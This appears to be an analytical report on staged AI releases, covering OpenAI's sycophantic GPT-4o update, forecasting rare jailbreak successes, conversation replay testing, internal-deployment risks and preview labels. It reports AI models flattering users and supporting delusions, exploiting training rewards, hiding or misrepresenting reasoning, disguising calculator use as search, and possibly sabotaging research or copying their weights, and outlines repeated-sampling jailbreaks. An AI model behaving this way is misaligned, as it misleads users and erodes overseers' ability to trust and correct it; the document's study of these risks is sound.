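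Somebody who discovers how to get past a model's safeguards at 1 per cent access has a reason to keep quiet until the model is everywhere, since an early attack gives the developer a chance to fix the weakness before the model is widely available. Attackers can also repeat a request until they get a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, without any special tricks, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests when they took only its most likely answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. A hosted service could notice and block an account that sent the same dangerous request 10,000 times, but nobody can do that for downloaded weights.

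Some harms are never reported to the company. A man who loses money on a chatbot's bad advice may blame the market. The father who took the wrong dose may not know that his daughter had asked a chatbot. If d is zero, 1/d is infinite, and adding users or weeks to the release will not reveal the fault. The company itself then has to look for the harm, for example by having pharmacists read randomly chosen conversations or by asking customers a month later how they are.

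It is hard to define a trial for an agent, which may take hundreds of actions in one task. These actions depend on each other, because an early mistake affects everything that follows. Ten thousand actions without a failure, spread over 100 tasks, are therefore closer to 100 trials than to 10,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate per task is 3 per cent. Checking each action separately may not show whether the whole task was free of failures, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

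### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users missed the problem because it did not measure flattery. The behaviour was common enough for users to notice within days, so a larger trial would probably not have helped.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a training reward for the kinds of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

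Before the launch, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, which compared users of the new version with users of the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. It was a poor independent check because OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings in training.

Some of the expert testers had found the model slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had only some testers' vague unease to weigh against good metrics.

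OpenAI finished the staged rollout on Friday 25 April and only then monitored early use for two days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday, before the full rollback began, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. The rollback took a day because the company wanted to avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old model back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

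OpenAI withdrew the update within five days of first releasing it, which is quick, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Limiting the update to 1 per cent of users for a week would have exposed far fewer of them. It might also have delayed the discovery of the problem, because OpenAI's own figures would still have looked good and fewer people would have complained in public.

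In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed its reliance on users' immediate reactions and admitted that it had paid too little attention to how people's use of the chatbot changes over months. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before launch. In a second account, on 2 May, it promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It was also adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

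Letting testers' doubts block a launch addresses the actual error. The alpha phase may help less, because volunteers are not typical users and can also enjoy flattery. A week of testing by any group is too short to detect some of the harms at issue. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and families later sued the company over GPT-4o's part in conversations that had gone on for months.

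### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that records only whether a model refused a dangerous request doesn't show whether the model would comply once in 50 attempts or once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for each test query, which they call the query's elicitation probability, and used it to forecast failures in much larger deployments.

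If people send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one bad answer is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the same formula as for a trial, but with a separate p for each query. Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A tester with 1,000 queries has probably not seen the worst query in a set of 100,000, and so has to extrapolate its probability.

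Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

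Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 gets a bad answer once in 10^6 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10^4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. The worst query in 10,000 would then get a bad answer once in about 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 once in about 60. A model that never failed in the test could fail often at that scale.

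To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the first method's average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of its forecasts must have been very far off.

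Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text. This takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled actual answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful content. Their forecasts of whether any query would elicit such an answer more than half the time were correct in 75 per cent of cases.

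In the study by Jones and colleagues, deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas going from 10,000 test queries to a billion a day requires extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, and the study did not examine attackers who adapt to the model.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic prompts that real users had written, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The paper shows mathematically that forecasts are too low when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, because the forecast then reflects only the ordinary inputs. In one example, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

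They propose training the model so that its worst scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, a password game and a grid world with traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the worst cases riskier. The improvement on the real toxic prompts was smaller. A developer would have to know which kind of failure to train for, but a limited release is most useful for finding failures nobody has thought of.

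Measuring very small probabilities also takes many samples, but progress on this problem is clearer. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. They sample from that version and correct for the difference, so an answer that the unsafe version gives 100 times as often as the original counts as one hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many. They also found that a harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on a closed model only with the developer's help.

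### Replaying old conversations

A developer with an existing product can also test a new model without exposing anyone to it. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had stripped of identifying details, deleted the old model's last response and had a new model write another. They then counted how often the new responses broke the rules. This resembles the shadow testing that software companies use, except that the conversations are older.

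One advantage of replaying real conversations over running ordinary safety tests is that the model is less likely to behave better because it has noticed the test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, recognised at least 98.9 per cent of the material from ordinary tests. It labelled only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests.

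The researchers compared their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with what happened after several GPT-5 releases. The forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. When a rate changed by at least that much, the replay forecasts were right about whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, 92 per cent of the replay forecasts were correct, compared with 54 per cent of those based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

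The results for GPT-5.4 are weaker. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better in most of the categories where the rate changed substantially. The researchers also improved their method after GPT-5.4 came out, so the final forecasts weren't strictly made before release, but the team had not yet seen the outcomes.

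The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce. The same method, applied in retrospect, would have revealed calculator hacking before it appeared in GPT-5.1.

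A replay might have caught GPT-4o's flattery if someone had graded the responses for it. It could not have shown how weeks of flattery affected people, because it generates only one response and no user reacts to it. It also relies on what people asked the old model, so it is a poor test of a new feature that changes what they ask. Like any other trial, it can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replayed ones, but at a billion conversations a day it would happen 100 times a day.

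## Arguments for and against staging as a safety practice

A staged rollout cannot find every failure, so whether it is worth the delay depends on what else it achieves and what it costs.

### Arguments for staging

The simplest argument for staging is that a new model has faults its developer has not found, and each additional user gives those faults another chance to cause harm. A developer that releases the model to a few people first and fixes the problems that arise therefore harms fewer people than one that releases it to everyone at once.

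One argument against staging is that it also delays benefits. Suppose a new version of the pharmacy's chatbot would prevent 60 dangerous drug combinations a day among 2 million customers and cause 20 dangerous errors of its own. Holding it at 1 per cent for four weeks would then lead to about 1,100 more dangerous mistakes than releasing it to everyone. But the pharmacy doesn't know in advance that the version is good. If it caused 2,000 errors a day instead of 20, and the pharmacy took four days to withdraw it, a full release would lead to about 7,700 more mistakes than a release to 1 per cent. On these invented numbers, the four-week stage is worthwhile if the chance of getting the bad version is more than about one in eight. For a minor update the chance may well be lower, and a shorter stage would make more sense.

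OpenAI has argued that real use reveals what tests miss. In July 2026, after its staff saw unexpected failures in a long-running model, it wrote that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. If this is right, a developer needs some real use before it can judge a model. But the episode supports a small first step much better than a large one, because OpenAI found the failures while only some of its own employees had access. A public launch would have revealed the same failures at greater risk.

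Staging may also give people outside the company time to prepare. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person) lets the public and policymakers understand the systems, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. If security teams receive a model two months before the public, they can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have the same tool. This works only if they finish the repairs before attackers steal the model or get a similar one elsewhere.

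Keeping a model from the public for a time helps defenders, but people can hardly adapt to a model they have never used. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on a blog of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, offers the guess that a release to selected partners forgoes most of the benefits of a public one. A company that cites both defense and public adaptation as reasons for a restricted release should say which one it is acting on, because a long restriction helps defenders and hinders adaptation.

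Finally, supporters point out that a developer can withdraw access to a hosted model but not to published weights. Toh and Jain (2026) add in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the host can also monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse and update safeguards. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's downloadable Llama 2 models for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model therefore reveals little about altered versions.

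But these powers come from hosting the model, so a developer that opens a hosted model to everyone on the first day still has all of them. Staging makes them easier to use, because a company can switch off a model for 500 testers with little disruption, whereas switching it off for thousands of businesses that depend on it may itself cause harm.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI releases successive models early so that everyone can learn from each one before the next arrives. It calls this approach "iterative deployment", which people easily confuse with a staged rollout, where a company releases one model to larger and larger groups of users.

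In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI bases the doctrine on how it now expects AI to progress, which is through a continuous series of increasingly useful systems rather than a sudden leap to AGI. It argues that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so the company should release each system to learn about misuse, give society time to adapt and spread the benefits. If AGI came as a sudden leap, developers could only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants.

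The premises about learning don't fully support the conclusion. Learning from a system requires somebody to use it, but not necessarily the whole public. Only the argument about society adapting requires a wide release.

A company can combine iterative deployment with staging by releasing every model early but moving from 1 per cent of users to all of them over a few weeks. The two practices conflict when a stage produces an unclear result. Under staging, the developer should hold until it understands the result, but under iterative deployment, waiting makes the technology less safe because nobody outside the company learns anything in the meantime. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's post, arguing that it subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Expert testers'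 vague unease about the GPT-4o update would not have met that standard.

OpenAI and Brundage also disagree about the slow release of GPT-2. In its post, OpenAI calls the release an example of "outsized caution". Brundage replies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, that it already followed the iterative philosophy. He has a good case, since OpenAI released four versions in nine months and studied each before publishing the next. Nobody found much misuse afterwards, but that doesn't show the caution was a mistake, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm it guards against doesn't occur.

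People sometimes object that staging leads to larger jumps in what the public can use. This happens when a company skips models, or when it holds one back for much longer than the last and then releases a far better one. A constant delay does not have this effect, because if a company releases every model six months late, the public gets the same models in the same order, six months later.

OpenAI accepts that developers should not rely on learning by release above some level of capability. Its *AI progress and recommendations* calls it obvious that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". Near that level, a developer would need evidence of alignment and control before release, so iterative deployment could no longer supply it.

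### Objections to staging

The consent objection is that a limited release is an experiment on the public that the company has no right to run. Researchers ordinarily need informed consent from the people they experiment on. A customer whose account number happens to fall in the first 1 per cent usually has not given it, and a bystander never does.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* says that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in how it develops, and that iterative deployment has helped by giving people first-hand experience to draw on. However, having a say in the future of AI is different from agreeing to take part in a particular test. A better reply to the objection about consent is that a full release without a trial exposes more people without asking for any more consent than a trial does. The objection is therefore a reason to change how companies run trials rather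 than to abandon them. Companies could tell users that they have a new version, describe the suspected risks and let them switch back. Letting people leave would make the sample slightly less representative, but that seems a small drawback for a chatbot that advises on medicines. Bystanders would still have no choice, so their protection has to come from someone else's review.

Other critics want proof of safety before any release. Wasil and colleagues argued in 2024 for "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show in advance that its activities keep risks below an acceptable threshold. They place the burden of proof on the developer because it creates the risk and profits from it, and because some harms are irreversible. Amodei's proposed checkpoints are similar. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a model that reached a defined capability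 level would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use.

The main problem is getting the evidence. By the rule of three, a developer relying on trials alone would need about 3 billion conversations without a failure to show that the failure happens less than once in a billion conversations. The developer would have to rely on other evidence, such as a demonstration that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards withstand determined attackers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that the science of risk assessment can yet avoid contested judgement calls. He still wants governments to be able to block releases and internal use, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks in the public interest. Requiring proof in advance seems right for harms that nobody would accept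 even once. For common and reparable faults, such as a chatbot's poor explanations, this requirement would demand more evidence than a small trial needs to provide.

A restricted release also gives its first users an advantage. If a bank gets a powerful model two months before its competitors, it can use the model to write software and win customers as well as to repair its defences. If the model is powerful enough, the advantage is also political. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists as a benefit of public release that it gives many people frontier capabilities, which makes it harder for a few to concentrate power.

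Toh and Jain propose that independent evaluation bodies, rather than developers, certify which tier of access a system belongs in, and that access to the most capable systems be granted according to legitimate need and responsibility. This would limit favouritism by companies, but governments can have favourites too, as the dispute over who could use GPT-5.6 suggested. Short stages with published criteria would reduce the advantage favoured users gain, whoever selects them.

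Competition may turn the stages into a formality. A company that expects to lose customers to a faster rival has a reason to set conditions it knows it will meet. Anthropic once promised to stop training a model that reached a specified threshold unless it could be certain of safety, but dropped the promise in 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

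Amodei accepts that competition can lead companies to lower their standards, but believes it can also lead them to raise them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, and it is hard to check.

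*Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post from 2026, objects that when Anthropic delayed its next training run, nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. But the post also quotes Amodei's statement that holding back Claude Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", which is evidence that not every stage is a formality. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of the competitive pressure to release early. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for one that would let governments stop or discourage the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe.

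A last objection is that staging would be superfluous if everything else worked. A limited release has little left to catch if a developer has tests that reliably find dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error, has safeguards that resist attack and monitors use closely, and if the new model is only slightly better than the last. The reasoning is sound, but tests are rarely that reliable. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests missed the failures of its long-running model, and the launch tests for GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy. The objection does suggest concentrating staging on large advances and on products whose other safeguards are weak or new, with little more than a quick check for small updates.

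### The dispute over delaying public release

Most of these arguments assume that a model does no harm until the company releases it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, disputes this. Before release, thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, and the model itself could pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Testing just before the public launch prevents none of this if staff have already used the model for months. The risk of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the weights, even if nobody uses the model.

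METR considers testing before launch probably necessary, but argues that companies should also test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, forecast what their next model will be able to do, and secure their weights before training more powerful models. It also says they should publish how they make these decisions and protect whistleblowers. METR argues that a company that develops a dangerous model in secret puts the public at risk without the public's knowledge or consent.

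*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that the delay can itself be harmful. Its main argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies use their best internal models to help build the next ones.
2. If an internal model that automates this research has harmful goals, or serves only a few people, its successors will probably be the same.
3. The best time to intervene is therefore before that internal use, and a later check on the public release may come too late.
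4. Holding back only the public release leaves the internal work running, while outsiders see less of what AI can do and have less power to respond.
5. Companies should therefore not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

The author concedes that delaying release helps against misuse in the near term, but thinks delay has unclear effects on misuse over roughly one to five years and is likely but not certain to be bad after that. The concession is substantial because near-term misuse includes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. The author thinks the largest drawback of release may be that rivals could use a released model to speed up their own AI research. On balance the author still favours release, and thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, but is "far from confident" about the policy conclusions.

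Whether the delay is justified depends largely on how dangerous current models are when the public can use them. The post rates the catastrophic risk from models like Mythos as quite low, but someone who thinks it is higher could accept all five steps and still want the delay. The second step is also uncertain, because researchers might detect and correct harmful goals between one model and the next.

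By November 2026, staff at the leading companies were having a similar argument. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be safely released. She cites more than two dozen sources, who told her that the most advanced models exploit flaws in their training rewards and sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, which could offer outsiders selected products based on them. Others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety.

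Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may slow down even when this is costly. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills's sources are anonymous, and their accounts are better evidence of what employees fear than of how dangerous the models are. But Anthropic conceded METR's main point in its reply. The reply is also an argument against keeping the best models internal, unless the company restricts their internal use as well.

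*Beware delaying public deployment* raises the concern that holding developers liable for substantial harm would discourage public release but not internal use, because internal use "doesn't cause direct harm". That is no longer true. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If liability covered harm to outsiders from internal use, developers would have less reason to keep using a dangerous model without releasing it.

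Brinton is one of two writers who have proposed tying internal use to public release. In *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), he argues that companies should use only publicly released models for their own research. Using a METR chart of Anthropic's models, he calculated that the best internal model led the best public one by an average of about 5 points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. The average was 5.4 points when he accounted for the time that Claude Fable, the version of Mythos with added safeguards, was unavailable to the public.

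In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) builds on Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop a better one. Patel would require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days of that time. He argues that if a company's monitoring cannot catch a model helping someone make a weapon, it cannot catch the same model corrupting its successor's training. He also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because each release takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions that slows research, and because a delay of the same length hides a larger advance as progress speeds up.

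Patel's comparison is persuasive for models that might act against their developers, but less so for misuse. A model that does exactly what people ask might be safe with 200 vetted engineers and dangerous with 100 million strangers. Patel partly allows for this by letting companies add safeguards to the public version, including refusals of advanced AI research. But then the public would never see how the model behaves when it does AI research, which is the use that worries him most. Ninety days of public use would reveal other faults and show people what AI can do, but the company would still need to test the model's research work separately.

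Lifland's forecasts give a rough idea of how long such rules might delay AI development. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. Postponing one training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they illustrate why pausing one activity achieves little if the rest continues.

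METR, Patel and the AI Futures writers all want controls on internal use, and disagree mainly about how early the public should get the model. A rollout plan can provide those controls by treating internal use as the first stage, with its own tests, limits and conditions for moving on. If that stage reveals a fault serious enough to postpone the public release, the company should also stop using the model to build the next one until it has fixed the fault.

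### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has the best-known system of staged testing on people. In phase 1 of a drug trial, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen volunteers to learn which doses are safe. In phase 2, they give it to a larger group of patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator waits for these results before deciding whether the company may sell the drug.

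Drug trials, like AI rollouts, expand to larger groups in stages, but they follow much stricter rules. Participants must give informed consent and may leave at any time. An independent ethics committee must approve the plan before the first dose. Large trials normally also have a monitoring board, separate from the researchers, that sees the results as they arrive and applies stopping rules written in advance. The board can stop a trial because the drug is harming people, or because it works so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong.

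| Safeguard in drug trials | Nearest equivalent in AI | What the AI rollout lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | The organisations in Google's Fairwind programme chose to take part | OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o assigned users to the new version, and promised an opt-in phase for some updates only afterwards |
| Outside review before the start | Four outside assessors examine OpenAI's models and safeguards | The assessors report problems, but OpenAI decides whether to go ahead |
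| Stopping rules set in advance | OpenAI paused its long-running model after it saw failures | For GPT-4o, OpenAI had no settled rule for testers' doubts that conflicted with good trial results |
| Independent decision to resume | Anthropic paused general releases until its misuse classifiers improved | Anthropic decides when they are good enough |

The US government has moved some way towards outside review. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* (2026) describes an executive order that asks companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release and divides testing among several national security agencies. A drug regulator has more power, since a company cannot begin a trial or sell a new drug without its permission.

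AI companies could adopt most of these safeguards without the many years that drug development takes. The pharmacy could ask its 500 testers for consent, have an outside doctor approve the plan, and give that doctor the power to stop the trial. These steps would be wasteful for every small change to a chatbot's tone, so the safeguards should be stricter when a failure could cause more harm.

The comparison with drug trials has limits. A drug's chemical composition stays the same from one phase to the next, while a developer may alter a model every week, and each substantial change makes earlier results less relevant. A drug also mainly endangers the people who take it, so their consent covers most of the risk. METR similarly argues that product testing suits goods whose main danger is to the consumer, whereas a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even before its release.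 METR instead compares developing such models to research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where security rules apply long before anyone uses the work.

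## What a preview label does for a company's public image

An AI company can call a chatbot experimental and open it to everyone the same day, whereas a drug company can generally give an experimental medicine only to people in a trial. The label may change what people expect of the chatbot and how harshly they judge the company when something goes wrong, even though it does not make the answers any safer.

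### How a label can work on an audience

Most obviously, a preview label changes what customers expect. If the pharmacy chain advertises its chatbot as "a pharmacist in your pocket" and it gives a wrong dose, customers will feel misled, but if the pharmacy called it an experiment, some will feel that they should have known better. A defender of the label would say that it is accurate and that a customer who expects mistakes will check the dose on the packet. A sceptic would answer that many customers won't check, so the label mainly lowers the standard they hold the pharmacy to.

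A company can also use a preview label to present a failure as a finding, since experiments are expected to produce surprises. This is fair if the company records the errors, looks for the cause and changes the product. It is less convincing if nobody can say what the experiment was meant to test or what result would have ended it.

Requests for feedback make users feel like participants. Users notice faults that engineers would never have thought to look for, and they do this work without pay. Someone who has helped improve a product may also be slower to complain about it in public.

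Finally, the label lets a company launch a product before it is willing to vouch for it. Some people would rather have a flawed tool now than a good one next year, and they lose nothing if they understand the flaws. But the company benefits more, because it gains customers and a lead over its rivals if the product succeeds, and can excuse a failure by saying the product was only a preview.

Both readings can be true of the same launch. Outsiders rarely learn why a company chose the preview label, so they have to judge by what the company said and did before and after the product failed.

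### ChatGPT as a research preview

In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said the chatbot would be free during the "research preview", and it accompanied that label with specific warnings and a way to report problems. It said that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and explained why this was hard to fix. It also asked users for feedback, particularly examples of harmful output in ordinary use, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

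OpenAI's staff seem to have expected a small audience. According to a passage from The Atlantic that the programmer Willison (2023) reposted, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days and 100 million by January, by some estimates cited in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). OpenAI had not capped the number of users, so what its staff had jokingly called a "low-key research preview" became one of the largest product launches in history.

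According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, OpenAI's executives had planned to release a newer model, GPT-4, early in 2023, but they decided to release a chatbot built on an older model first. Some feared that a rival would bring out a chatbot before them, and they also thought that feedback on the older model would help them improve the new one. OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days after that decision.

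Within days of ChatGPT's launch, people were posting its mistakes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "incredibly limited" in tweets quoted by VentureBeat and said it was a mistake to rely on it "for anything important right now". The Decoder suspected "clever expectation management" but agreed with him about the weaknesses. His tweets after the failures matched the launch post, which supports the more charitable reading that his warning was sincere.

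The reception of Galactica, which Meta withdrew about two weeks before ChatGPT's release, suggests that a warning alone doesn't protect a company's image. Galactica's website also warned that language models make things up. But Meta presented Galactica as a tool for science, where invented references are a serious fault, whereas many people saw ChatGPT as a clever toy. The two products differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the label.

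OpenAI kept the words "Free Research Preview" on the ChatGPT website well into 2023, although it had started selling a subscription in February. By then the label was no longer a good indication of the scale of the release.

### Bard as an experiment

Google introduced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 with an advert that called it "a launchpad for curiosity" (Olson, 2023, *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). In the advert, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken that picture in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value in a day. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the error showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting with outside testers that week, after it had already advertised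 Bard.

Six weeks later, Google opened Bard to the public in far more cautious terms. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, the Google executives Hsiao and Collins (2023) called it "an early experiment" and pointed out one of its mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant. Google also warned users in a pop-up that Bard would not always be right. 9to5Google (2023) noticed quieter signs of caution, such as the lack of a prominent logo and Google's decision to keep Bard out of its other products. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*, reported that Pichai warned staff that "things will go wrong".

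Besides changing its wording, Google required people to sign up, opened access first in the United States and Britain, capped the length of each conversation, and added a button for checking answers with its search engine. These measures could all reduce harm.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. They said Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them "experiments". Before Bard launched, one employee called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

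According to the same report, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled members of her team who had concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with more safeguards and "appropriate disclaimers". Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors. Still, by Gennai's own account, limiting the launch and adding disclaimers were part of the response to a finding that Bard was unready, and a disclaimer does little about dangerous diving advice unless it stops people from following it.

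Google was also unclear about whether testing was over. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, said Google had "reached the limit of the testing phase of this experiment" and now wanted to roll Bard out gradually, according to The Guardian's *GOOGLE LAUNCHES BARD CHATBOT AS IT RUSHES TO CATCH UP* (2023). Seven weeks later, Google dropped the waiting list and opened Bard in more than 180 countries, but it still called the product an experiment.

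### AI Overviews, from opt-in to everyone

Google's AI answers in search were much closer to a trial at first. In May 2023, Google's *Supercharging Search with generative AI* invited people in the United States to sign up for an experiment in Search Labs, where the company tests new features. Google admitted that search "will not always get it right" and limited the types of query that would produce an AI answer.

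The experiment had an end date of December 2023 for American users, but Google removed it that month, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative Experience December End Date Removed* (2023). A Google help page had warned that such dates might change, and Search Engine Land concluded that the date had "zero meaning". In March 2024, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google had started to show the answers to a small group of American searchers who had not opted in. This was a sensible next step, since volunteers are not typical users, but it took away those searchers' choice about taking part.

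On 14 May 2024, Google began releasing the feature, now called AI Overviews, to everyone in the United States. Reid (2024), Google's head of search, wrote in *Generative AI in Search* that hundreds of millions of people would have it that week. She promised that "Google will take care of the legwork" and did not repeat the earlier warning about mistakes. A small note under the answers still called generative AI experimental.

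Within days, people were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. In *AI Overviews*, Google explained that people had hardly ever asked about eating rocks before, and that almost the only page to discuss it was satire. The glue advice came from a joke on a discussion forum. The company complained of faked screenshots and of searches that seemed designed to cause errors, but admitted that some "odd, inaccurate or unhelpful" answers were real. It announced more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on advice from forums.

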